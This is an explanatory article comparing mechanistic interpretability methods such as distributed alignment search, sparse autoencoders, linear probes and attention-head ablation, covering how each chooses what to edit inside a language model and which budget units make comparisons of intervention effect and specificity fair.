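# Comparing interpretability methods by intervention effect and specificity on a common budget

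## What does it take to compare interpretability methods fairly?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network to explain its behaviour. Different methods attribute a concept or skill to different things: a group of neurons, a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a set of attention heads. To test such a choice, researchers intervene on the chosen part, changing it while the network runs. They measure how much the intended behaviour changes (the effect) and how much other behaviours stay the same (the specificity).

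Overwriting a large part of a network changes its behaviour more easily than overwriting a small part. A fair comparison of two methods on such tests therefore has to hold some quantity equal, called the budget, such as the number of dimensions edited or the number of parameters fitted.

### From a prompt to output probabilities

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which vary with the prompt, unlike its parameters, which are numbers fixed by training. Researchers often call any single number in an activation vector a "neuron".

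Today's language models are nearly all transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains a set of attention heads and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both compute an update from the vector they receive and add it to that vector. The running total, one vector per token and layer, is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

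h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the token's initial vector and the other terms are what the heads and the MLP of each layer added. In Llama2-7B, a model from 2023 on which researchers have run many of these tests, there are 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 numbers.

An attention head carries information from one token to another. It uses the residual stream to compute a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets in the mixture the head adds to the stream. In the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", a head can move information from "Paris" to "of", where the model predicts the next word. An MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time.

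After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If "Europe" has the highest probability, the model outputs "Europe".

Attention heads and MLPs affect later layers only through the residual stream, so an experimenter can pause the computation at some layer, overwrite part of the vector there, and let the remaining layers run as usual. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this only at the last token of the entity's name in *RAVEL*, a benchmark built on facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs and other entities. They call this a simplification because information about an entity such as Paris may be spread across several tokens and layers.

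### Why not look for the right neuron?

The most convenient unit would be a neuron that responds to only one concept, and early work looked for such neurons. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to humans, and changing one such neuron disturbs the behaviour tied to each concept.

Part of the explanation is that no operation in the residual stream singles out the individual numbers. One could rotate the whole coordinate system and adjust the weights to match, and the network would compute the same thing, so nothing forces a concept to line up with one axis. Inside an MLP, however, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so the axes there do have a special status. Another explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.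 Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is not an established fact about large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give every concept its own.

Researchers have moved to other units. A single vector captures a concept that lies along one direction, while a concept that takes up several dimensions needs a subspace. If there are thousands of concepts and only a few are active at a time, researchers can train a dictionary of directions, for example with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). All of these approaches rely on the assumption that concepts correspond to linear structures in activation space. The assumption works often enough to be useful, but it has known counterexamples, such as features that interact nonlinearly.

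Neurons and attention heads are already in the model. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that finding a direction that cuts across neurons takes an extra module, such as a classifier or an autoencoder. That module has its own parameters and training data, and it is not obvious whether a comparison should count these toward the method's budget.

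### One frame for many methods

Most of these methods perform the same operation in different coordinates. A function F, the featurizer, maps an activation vector h to new coordinates F(h), and each method specifies a set of those coordinates to change. The experimenter gives them new values, leaves the others alone, applies the inverse of F to get an ordinary activation back, and lets the model finish its run. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory behind this operation, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark on it.

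For a causal subspace of k dimensions, F is a rotation whose first k coordinates span the subspace. (Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation from the outcomes of interventions.) Let the columns of a matrix U be k perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, let h be the activation on the current prompt and h′ the activation on another prompt. Replacing the k coordinates of h with those of h′ then gives

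h* = h + U Uᵀ (h′ − h)

In words, take the difference between the two activations, keep only the part that lies in the subspace, and add that part to h.

In a toy case with two neurons, let h = (3, 1) and h′ = (1, 5), and let the subspace be the single direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference h′ − h is (−2, 4), and its part along the direction is (1, 1). Adding that part to h gives the edited activation (4, 2). Both neurons have changed, although the edit had only one dimension. The gap between the neurons, which the perpendicular coordinate measures, stays at 2. The size of the edit can therefore be counted as one dimension or as two neurons.

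The other methods fit the frame as follows.

- A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from h. The directions that influence its prediction span a subspace; F is a rotation that puts these first, and they are the coordinates to change.
- For an SAE, F is the encoder and the decoder stands in for the inverse. The chosen coordinates are one or more SAE features. Huang and colleagues used an SAE that turns the 4,096 numbers of Llama2-7B's residual stream into 16,384 features.
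- A binary mask supplies only the choice of coordinates. It can select raw neurons, in which case F does nothing, or it can select among SAE features.
- For attention heads, F again does nothing. If h holds the outputs of all the heads in a layer side by side, one head is simply a block of coordinates.

SAEs and heads fit less neatly than the other entries. A rotation has an exact inverse, but an SAE's decoder only approximately reconstructs the encoder's input. Passing an activation through the SAE therefore alters the model slightly before anyone edits a feature, and the larger the reconstruction error, the less we can learn about the original model from the test. Replacing a head's output changes one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, while editing a subspace of the stream changes everything earlier components have added along those directions. These are different kinds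 of edit even when they have the same number of dimensions.

### Three ways to change the chosen coordinates

The frame does not fix which new values the coordinates should take. There are three common ways to choose them, and an example from Huang and colleagues shows how they differ. Suppose a method has picked out coordinates that supposedly encode a city's continent. The unedited model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". A good edit to the continent should change the first answer and leave the second alone.

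In an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, the new values come from another prompt. The experimenter runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", records the values of the chosen coordinates, and inserts them while the model processes the Paris prompt. If the output becomes "Asia", that is evidence that the coordinates encode the continent. The experimenter then makes the same swap during "People in Paris speak". If the model still outputs "French", the coordinates separate continent from language, but if it outputs "Japanese", they also carried over information about Tokyo's language.

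The comparison needs both prompts. Swapping in the entire Tokyo vector should produce "Asia" but also "Japanese", while swapping nothing keeps "French" but also "Europe". A perfect edit may not exist for every pair of facts. A city's country determines its continent, so changing the continent while keeping the country would be incoherent. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in the model itself, in which case no method could score full marks on both prompts. The score therefore depends partly on which control question the experimenter chooses.

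The attraction of interchange is that each coordinate takes a value the model really produces on some input, and that the experimenter can predict a particular new answer. (The mixture of Paris and Tokyo coordinates may still be one that no real prompt yields.)

Ablation removes a contribution instead of replacing it with a meaningful one. The experimenter sets the chosen coordinates to zero or to their average over many inputs, adds noise, or inserts values from some other input. If the coordinates matter for the continent, "Europe" should lose probability, but the experimenter doesn't predict what should replace it. Geiger and colleagues note that for this reason ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how. Interchange interventions also insert values from another input, but there the experimenter predicts a specific answer instead of only a loss. Mueller and colleagues,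 in MIB, use "activation patching" to cover zeroing and noise as well, whereas Geiger and colleagues propose to keep the term for interchange interventions.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activation h, scaled by a strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. To push Paris towards Asia, v might be the average activation on Asian cities minus the average on European ones. The data determine the size of the change in an interchange, but in steering the experimenter sets α, and a large enough α can carry the activation outside the range that any input produces. Geiger and colleagues therefore argue that a successful interchange implies that one can control the model through the chosen coordinates, but successful steering does not imply that the model uses them. They imagine an activation vector that has the same value on every input. Swapping it between prompts can never change anything,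 but adding to it might change the output a great deal without showing how the model distinguishes Paris from Tokyo.

A score from one kind of intervention therefore does not carry over to another, even for the same coordinates in the same model.

### Why a raw score does not settle it

Suppose, using invented figures, that one team reports that swapping a learned subspace of 200 dimensions turns "Europe" into "Asia" on 80 percent of prompts, and another reports that swapping a single SAE feature does so on 30 percent. These results don't show that the subspace is the better unit, because it is 200 times as large, and a subspace with enough dimensions becomes the full vector, which changes everything when swapped. Dividing by size doesn't settle the comparison, because the result depends on how size is measured. The feature has far more effect per dimension edited, but the subspace has far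 more per parameter fitted, since 200 directions in Llama2-7B take 819,200 parameters, while an SAE of the size that Huang and colleagues trained has about 134 million.

The training data differ too. DAS fits its subspace to examples of the same kind of swaps that the test scores. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per type of entity without labels, and used labels only afterwards, to train a classifier that selected features. One SAE can also be used for many concepts, whereas a subspace fitted to the continent can't be used for the language. The number of places where a method intervenes also varies, from one for a subspace at a single layer to ten for a set of heads spread over ten layers.

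Some comparisons fail earlier, because the methods measure different things. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a probe's accuracy shows that a concept can be read from the activations, while an intervention shows that changing the activations changes the output. Either can be true without the other. Joshi and colleagues add that papers use "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism" for different underlying quantities, which makes results hard to compare even when the terms match.

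The field has no single accepted metric for comparing interpretability methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, lists this among the field's main problems. A year later, Barez and colleagues describe the metrics in use as incompatible. Researchers judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how far behaviour moves, although all three can be used to steer a model. Barez and colleagues offer a framework, which includes formulas for intervention effect and specificity, as a starting point for standardisation. MIB is the most systematic attempt so far to compare across methods, but it has separate tracks and scores for circuits and causal variables.

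There is no standard quantity called "specificity per parameter" or "effect per dimension". A comparison can fix any one of several budgets and report effect and specificity under it, and different budgets may favor different methods. Barez and colleagues recommend testing every chosen set of components against random sets of the same size, a safeguard that applies whichever budget is fixed. If 200 random dimensions turned "Europe" into "Asia" about as often as the 200 learned ones, the effect would be due to the number of dimensions rather than to which ones the method learned.

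## How does each method decide what to change inside a model?

Every method in this comparison edits an activation, but each chooses where to edit by optimising a different objective. DAS learns directions along which a swap produces a predicted answer. SAE training doesn't use answers, and probe training uses labels but doesn't edit the model. A method tends to do well on tests that resemble its training, so the training objectives matter when interpreting head-to-head results.

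### Distributed alignment search

DAS starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a model follows. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by computing a carry digit. On "17+25" the carry is 1 and the answer is 42, while on "30+47" the carry is 0. Mueller and colleagues use this pair in MIB to show what a swap should do. If only the carry moves from "30+47" into "17+25", the model should answer 32. Neither prompt has that answer on its own, so swapping in everything from "30+47" would fail. The edited prompt is called the base, the prompt that supplies the values is the source, and the answer the hypothesis predicts is the counterfactual answer.

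To find a subspace for the carry, the researcher fixes a layer, a token and a number of dimensions k, and starts from k random perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix U. The matrix P = U Uᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies in their span, and I − P keeps the rest. The edited activation is

h_new = P h_source + (I − P) h_base

which is the interchange formula from the introduction written as a sum of two parts. Training then repeats four steps:

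1. Run the model on the source prompt and store h_source.
2. Run it on the base prompt up to the same place, replace h_base with h_new, and let the run finish.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which for a one-token answer is −log p(counterfactual answer).
4. Follow the gradient of this loss to adjust U, leaving every weight of the model as it was.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), who introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why the directions need not line up with neurons. Their example is a two-neuron network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, coded as 0 or 1. Its neurons are

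h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂ and h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Moving the first input across should turn the answer from false to true. The base activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source activation is (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" and the hypothesis seems wrong. But the weights only rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If the experimenter rotates the activations back, the coordinates are the inputs themselves, and swapping the first one gives (1, 1). Rotated forward again, that is (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

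The same thing happened in a network that Geiger and colleagues trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal in both pairs, or unequal in both). Swapping learned subspaces gave the predicted answer on all the training pairs, while swapping the best set of whole neurons they tried gave it on 73 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

A flexible search can also find structure that training did not put there. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained, randomly weighted networks that performed the task no better than chance. DAS achieved nothing in small networks, but once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, DAS could increasingly steer the output as the hypothesis predicted. This is one reason an effective subspace may still be the wrong explanation.

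Researchers vary both k and the map. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) learns a single direction for each layer and position. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, and for most attributes either 512 or 2,048 did best on their development data. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any learnable invertible function in place of the rotation. Such a function could capture concepts that no linear subspace holds, but it also gives the search more freedom to fit.

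### Penalising side effects

The DAS loss doesn't penalize a subspace for carrying more than the intended concept. In BERT, a 2018 language model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Swapping it between inputs gave the predicted answer every time. But they could split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one of the words. The swap had worked by transferring these identities, from which the model could recompute the relation.

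Such extra content harms specificity. In Huang and colleagues' tests on cities, swapping the subspace that DAS had learned for the continent also changed the time zone 62 percent of the time. Their multi-task DAS therefore adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_cause + (average of L_iso over the other attributes)

L_cause is the ordinary DAS loss. L_iso uses the same swap on a question about a different attribute, with the original answer as the target. For example, if Tokyo's continent subspace is swapped into "People in Paris speak", the loss rises unless the model still answers "French". Each city in the benchmark has six attributes, so each subspace should change one and leave the other five alone.

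Multi-task DAS needs labelled examples for every attribute it protects, and it protects only those. A continent subspace could pass all five checks and still change what the model would write about the city's climate. Multi-task DAS also trains on the same kind of question that the benchmark uses to score specificity, although the test uses new cities or new prompts. Part of its advantage over methods that weren't trained on such questions therefore comes from the additional supervision.

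### Learning the number of dimensions

Plain DAS requires a separate search for each k. For a vector of 1,024 numbers that could mean 1,024 runs, so in practice researchers try a few sizes and may miss the best. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made k learnable in *Interpretability at Scale*. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns a full rotation R and two boundaries, b₁ and b₂, that mark off a block of the rotated coordinates. Coordinate i gets a weight between 0 and 1,

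m_i = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range, and β is a "temperature" that sets how sharp the boundaries are. The edited activation mixes base and source in these proportions:

h_new = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. For a coordinate five places inside the upper boundary, the second sigmoid is 0.62 when β is 10 and 0.99 when β is 1. Training starts with a high temperature, so that small shifts of a boundary change the output smoothly and the gradient can move it. It ends with a low one, and for the final test the experimenter rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

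Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, an instruction-following model from 2023, which had to say whether a price lay between two given amounts. They wrote four algorithms that all answer every unedited prompt correctly but predict different answers after a swap. For the two algorithms that compare the price with the lower bound, or with both bounds, swaps gave the predicted answer at least 85 percent of the time, which was Alpaca's accuracy on the task without swaps. For the other two, which use the midpoint of the interval or the interval as a whole, agreement peaked at about 72 percent, compared with about 60 percent for a random rotation. So the same search on the same model can succeed or fail depending on which hypothesized algorithm supplies the counterfactual answers.

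Learning the number of dimensions, k, doesn't guarantee that k will be small or the subspace good. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in two checkpoints of a model. The learned subspaces took up 2,137 and 2,102 of 4,096 dimensions. On 64 new pairs of problems, swapping the activations in these subspaces produced the exact predicted answer for 1 pair (1.6 percent) in one checkpoint and 8 pairs (12.5 percent) in the other. The low scores may mean that neither checkpoint stores a carry in that form, or that the search failed. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

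### Sparse autoencoders

SAE training uses activations but no hypothesis, prompt pairs or labels. In the version that Huang and colleagues trained, the encoder computes the feature activations f and the decoder computes the approximation ĥ as follows:

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

ĥ = W₂ f + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W's and b's are learned. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The loss is

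‖h − ĥ‖₂ + ‖f‖₁

The first term is the distance between the original and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Without it, a dictionary with more features than dimensions could reconstruct h perfectly with every feature active, which would make the features hard to interpret. Many implementations multiply the second term by a coefficient to balance accuracy and sparsity.

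Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so a small group of features must give a usable reconstruction by itself. In all of these designs, training favours features that reconstruct activations compactly. A separate selection step has to determine whether a feature matches a concept such as "continent" and whether changing it changes an answer.

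### Choosing features for a concept

The simplest way to choose a feature to change is to search by label. Researchers or a language model read the passages on which each feature is most active and write a short description. Anyone looking for features related to continents can then search the descriptions. But a label describes what activates a feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by removing the same feature in many contexts and recording how the logits changed. Few features in their three SAEs pushed the logits in one consistent direction.

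Huang and colleagues instead selected features using their classifier. They trained it with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, then kept the features whose weights exceeded a threshold. Others rank features by their correlation with the behaviour, or by the difference in average activation between prompts with and without the concept. All of these criteria depend on how features vary across ordinary prompts.

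Attribution uses the model's gradient to estimate what an edit would do. Let F be an output of interest, such as the log-probability of the answer, and Δ the planned change to the activation. The estimate is

α = average of Δᵀ ∇F

that is, the change multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to it. One backward pass per prompt yields the sensitivities for all features together, whereas ablating them one at a time takes a new run for each. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared the criteria in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selecting up to ten features per task on four pairs of a language model and an SAE. Ablating the features chosen by attribution had a larger average effect on held-out prompts than ablating those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, for every model and task. The estimate assumes a small edit, however. When they steered with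 five times a feature's largest observed activation, it was off by more than half its size in most cases. And the comparison concerns effect alone. A feature that moves the answer a great deal may move much else too.

A learned binary mask selects features by trying out swaps. In differential binary masking (DBM), each coordinate has an adjustable number m_i, and training blends base and source much as Boundless DAS does:

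h_new = (1 − σ(m/T)) ∘ h_base + σ(m/T) ∘ h_source

The temperature T falls during training until each coordinate comes almost entirely from one prompt or the other. The loss is again the cross-entropy on the counterfactual answer. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for large masks and applied the mask to raw neurons. Mueller and colleagues also applied it to SAE features and principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most.

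A mask over SAE features is trained with the same kind of supervision as DAS, but it can select only directions that the SAE already contains. It can also select a large number of them. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained masks without a penalty on the number of features selected. Hoang and colleagues used masks to find features that encode a city's country in SAEs with about 65,000 features each. The masks selected 12,900 features in an ordinary ReLU SAE, 2,828 in a TopK SAE and 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE.

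### What happens to the reconstruction error

An SAE reconstructs an activation h as ĥ, with error e = h − ĥ, so replacing h with the decoded features discards e. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h = (3, 1), ĥ = (2.6, 1.1), and the experimenter removes a feature that contributes (1, 0). Decoding the edited features gives (1.6, 1.1), which differs from h by (−1.4, 0.1). Removing the feature accounts for only (−1, 0) of that change. The rest comes from reconstruction error, and any damage it does would be wrongly attributed to the feature.

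Adding e back solves this. The edited activation becomes (2, 1), which differs from the original by exactly the feature's contribution. Because the decoder is linear, the edit reduces to

h_new = h + W₂(f_new − f)

and features that keep their values play no part in it. Mueller and colleagues add the base prompt's error back in all their SAE interventions, and so do Guo and colleagues. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does the same in a vision model, and also restricts the edit to the image patches that hold at least 80 percent of the feature's activation, because editing every patch could disturb parts of the image that have little to do with the feature.

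Restoring the error changes what the test measures. In a swap, the error comes from the base prompt, so anything the model stores about Paris that the SAE failed to capture stays in place, even when the experimenter swaps every feature for Tokyo's. This can limit the edit's effect, but it helps specificity because unrelated information also survives. A poor SAE therefore no longer damages the model's other answers, and its shortcomings show only as edits that are too weak.

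Hoang and colleagues compared the model running on the reconstruction with the model running on the reconstruction minus one feature. Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so the difference between them isolates the feature's effect. But the baseline is then a slightly altered model, in which a feature could matter more or less than in the original.

These choices make SAE scores hard to compare across benchmarks. Huang and colleagues selected features with a classifier and defined the inverse as the decoder alone, so the reconstruction error counts against the SAE. MIB trains a mask over the features and adds the reconstruction error back. A difference between the two sets of results could come from either change, or from the different models and SAEs.

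### From a probe to an edit

A linear probe assigns a weight vector to each value of a concept, such as each continent. The span of these vectors determines the probe's prediction, so it is the natural subspace to edit. But this subspace rarely contains every direction that encodes the concept. If an experimenter removes it and trains a new probe on what remains, the new probe can often still predict the concept.

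Iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a probe, projects the activations onto the directions the probe does not use (its null space), and repeats both steps on the result. It stops when a new probe can do no better than guessing. Each round removes more dimensions, so the researcher can control the total only by stopping early.

An adversarial probe has a fixed k. Training sets two components against each other: a matrix W, whose k rows are perpendicular unit vectors, and a classifier θ that sees only what is left after W's directions are gone. The objective is

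min over θ, max over W: cross-entropy of θ on (I − WᵀW) h

The classifier is trained to recover the concept, and W is trained to make it fail. Huang and colleagues trained such probes, then swapped the k directions between prompts, as in DAS, instead of erasing them. For concepts that a linear classifier predicts well, 32 or 128 dimensions usually worked best.

LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) computes its edit directly, without iterative training. The edit makes the average activation the same for every value of the concept, while moving the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. No linear classifier can then predict the concept better than a constant guess, and this holds only if the averages are equal. For a yes-or-no concept, the edit removes a single dimension. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept, and so may the model's later layers, which are also nonlinear.

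The difference-in-means method is simpler still. It uses the direction from the earlier steering example, the average activation on Asian cities minus the average on European ones. The experimenter can project this direction out instead of adding it. This makes the two averages equal, as LEACE does, but usually changes the activations more. The direction includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If most of the Asian cities in the sample are larger than the European ones, steering toward Asia also steers toward large cities.

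Probes are also limited to the labels they were trained on. Huang and colleagues' linear classifiers identified the continent of 96 percent of cities that were not in their training data. For past tense, their accuracy was close to 100 percent on familiar verbs in new prompts but 0 percent on new verbs. The failure on new verbs was almost inevitable, since nearly every verb has its own past tense and so needs its own label. A probe can score perfectly on such a concept by recognising individual verbs, and its subspace then encodes which verb is present rather than how the model forms the past tense.

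### Why a direction that predicts a concept may do nothing

None of these probe objectives checks whether later layers use the direction. In a minimal example from Guo and colleagues, two neurons always carry the same number, but the rest of the network uses only the second. Changing the first neuron alone therefore has no effect on the output. Yet a probe trained on that neuron predicts the output perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, which wrongly suggests that raising the neuron by 1 would raise the output by 1.

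More data would not help, because the two neurons never differ on ordinary prompts. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves activations in a direction in which natural prompts never vary, no statistic computed from natural activations and outputs can determine the size or sign of the edit's effect. The model's gradient can determine both, because it shows how the output responds in every direction. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions, but they analysed at most eleven prompts per group, which can span no more than ten dimensions. A larger sample might cover more of the edit.

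They also measured the gap in real models. They fitted probes that predict the model's log-probability for the correct answer from a feature's score at the last token, and compared each probe's coefficient with the attribution. The median attribution was only 3 to 5 percent as large as the coefficient. Their analysis splits the gap into three parts:

- The output may not be a straight-line function of the activation, so a slope fitted across prompts differs from the model's sensitivity on any one prompt.
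- The feature may vary together with others that the edit leaves alone, like the twin neurons in the example.
- The size of the edit may depend on the prompt. Ablating a feature changes nothing on prompts where it is inactive, and the model may be most sensitive on just those prompts where it is active.

When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored below chance partly because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicted exactly zero for any feature that never fires at the last token, the only position it covered. For about a third of the features in three of the four models, the probe predicted almost no change where the gradient showed a real one. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of these misses but still overestimated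 the effects.

DAS and binary masks avoid the problem of unused directions because their losses are computed after the model's later layers have run. Changing a direction that those layers don't use can't lower the loss.

### Removing an attention head

Attention heads require no learned coordinates, so the researcher chooses only which heads to change and what to replace their output with. Researchers can find the heads that matter for a task by replacing each head's output in turn and measuring the effect, but this is slow in large models. Attribution is faster because it estimates these effects from gradients. The more accurate variants that Mueller and colleagues tested average the gradient over five points between the original and the replacement instead of using the original alone. Researchers can also learn a mask over the connections between components.

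Let a(x) be a head's output on prompt x. The usual replacements remove different things:

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to 0. This removes everything, including any constant amount that the head adds on every prompt.
- **Mean ablation** uses the average of a(x) over many prompts, which removes what varies from prompt to prompt and keeps the constant part.
- **Resample ablation** uses the output on another prompt drawn at random. It removes the information about the current prompt and inserts information about the other.
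- **Counterfactual ablation** uses the output on a matched prompt, for instance the same sentence with different names, and removes only what differs between them.
- **Optimal ablation** uses a constant a* fitted by gradient descent so that the ablated model's predictions stay as close as possible to those of the full model. Like the mean, it removes what varies.

Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a head's output with the constant that harms the model least, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They point out that replacing an output can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing misleads those layers with the inserted value, either because it resembles a different prompt or because it conflicts with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the head's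 information matters. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the head conveys about the current prompt, so any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation does the least damage of the four because zero and mean ablation also insert constants, and the expected damage from resampling is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

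The difference is large in practice. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 11 percent as much as zeroing. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation is an effect of the zero value itself. The choice of method also changes how components rank in importance. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

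Optimal ablation is weak on specificity because the constant a* is fitted to one set of prompts. Its objective doesn't account for other tasks, where the same constant may cause errors in later layers. Counterfactual ablation requires a suitable matched prompt, which is easy to construct for sentences with names but may be impossible for broader behaviours. How well an ablation method performs also depends on the test. Mueller and colleagues found better circuits with counterfactual ablation than with mean or optimal ablation, but note that this is expected because their benchmark also uses counterfactual ablation to score circuits.

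### The methods side by side

None of these edits changes the model's weights, so the next run starts from the original model. The table uses a stricter definition, calling an edit "reversible" only if the experimenter could compute the original activation exactly from the edited one and saved copies of the values that the edit overwrote.

| Method | What it learns from | What it edits | Reversible? |
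|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Prompt pairs with counterfactual answers | k learned directions | Yes, from k saved coordinates |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, plus questions whose answers should not change | k learned directions | Yes, from k saved coordinates |
| Boundless DAS | Prompt pairs with counterfactual answers | A block of rotated coordinates of learned size | Yes, from the saved block |
| Binary mask on neurons | Prompt pairs with counterfactual answers | The selected neurons | Yes, from their saved values |
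| SAE, decoder output only | Unlabelled activations; labels, gradients or prompt pairs for selection | The selected features and, unintentionally, the rest of the vector | No, the reconstruction error is lost |
| SAE, error added back | The same | The selected features' contributions only | Yes, from the saved feature activations |
| Adversarial probe, used for swaps | Activations with concept labels | k directions that hide the concept when removed | Yes, from k saved coordinates |
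| Iterative null-space projection, LEACE | Activations with concept labels | Every direction needed to defeat a linear classifier | Yes, from the saved removed part |
| Difference in means, used for steering | Averages over two labelled sets of prompts | One direction, by a chosen amount | Yes, by subtracting the same vector |
| Head ablation | Nothing for zero; sample prompts for mean and resample; matched prompts for counterfactual; a fitted constant for optimal | The whole output of each chosen head | Yes, from the saved head outputs |

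## What should count as a method's budget?

A budget can be measured in at least five units, not counting how far an edit moves the activation or how many layers it changes. Each unit suits some methods better than others.

- The number of dimensions edited limits how much of the activation an experimenter can overwrite. Single SAE features and steering directions look cheapest in this unit.
- The number of parameters fitted for the concept limits how freely a search can adapt to its examples. This favours selecting from existing parts, such as heads, neurons or the features of a finished SAE.
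- The number of parameters fitted in total also includes whatever the researcher trained beforehand. It favours heads and probes and counts heavily against SAEs.
- The number of bits needed to name a selection reflects how many alternatives the researcher could have picked. Heads do best because a model has few of them.
- The number of labelled examples measures how much outside knowledge of the concept went into the method. SAE training needs none, though choosing the features usually does.

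### A worked example

Llama2-7B has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Suppose four researchers each pick something to represent a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a city is in Europe.

The first method trains a linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant, for a total of 4,097 parameters. An edit along the probe's weight vector changes one dimension.

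The second learns a subspace of 164 dimensions, which is 4 percent of the width. Huang and colleagues give that percentage for multi-task DAS, although the nearest size they tested was 128. Storing the subspace takes 164 × 4,096 = 671,744 numbers, but they are not all free to vary. Requiring k vectors to have length 1 and be perpendicular imposes k(k+1)/2 constraints. Rotating the vectors within the subspace makes no difference to the edit, which removes another k(k−1)/2 degrees of freedom. Together these come to k², so with d for the width, the number of free parameters is

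kd − k² = k(d − k) = 164 × 3,932 = 644,848

The third researcher uses one feature of an SAE with 16,384 features. The SAE has 134 million parameters, split about evenly between the encoder and the decoder. Once the SAE is trained, specifying one feature takes only 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

The fourth picks an attention head. Its query, key, value and output matrices have 4,096 × 128 weights each, or about 2.1 million in total. The head computes 128 numbers, which its output matrix maps into the residual stream, so its output can vary in at most 128 dimensions. There are 1,024 heads, so specifying one takes 10 bits. The weights came with the model, so the researcher fitted none of them.

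The table compares the four choices. For the probe and the subspace, the last column assumes 16 bits per free parameter.

| Choice | Dimensions edited | Parameters fitted for the concept | Parameters fitted in total | Bits to specify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | 1 | 4,097 | 4,097 | about 66,000 |
| Learned subspace | 164 | 644,848 | 644,848 | about 10.3 million |
| One SAE feature | 1 | 0 | about 134 million | 14 |
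| One attention head | up to 128 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

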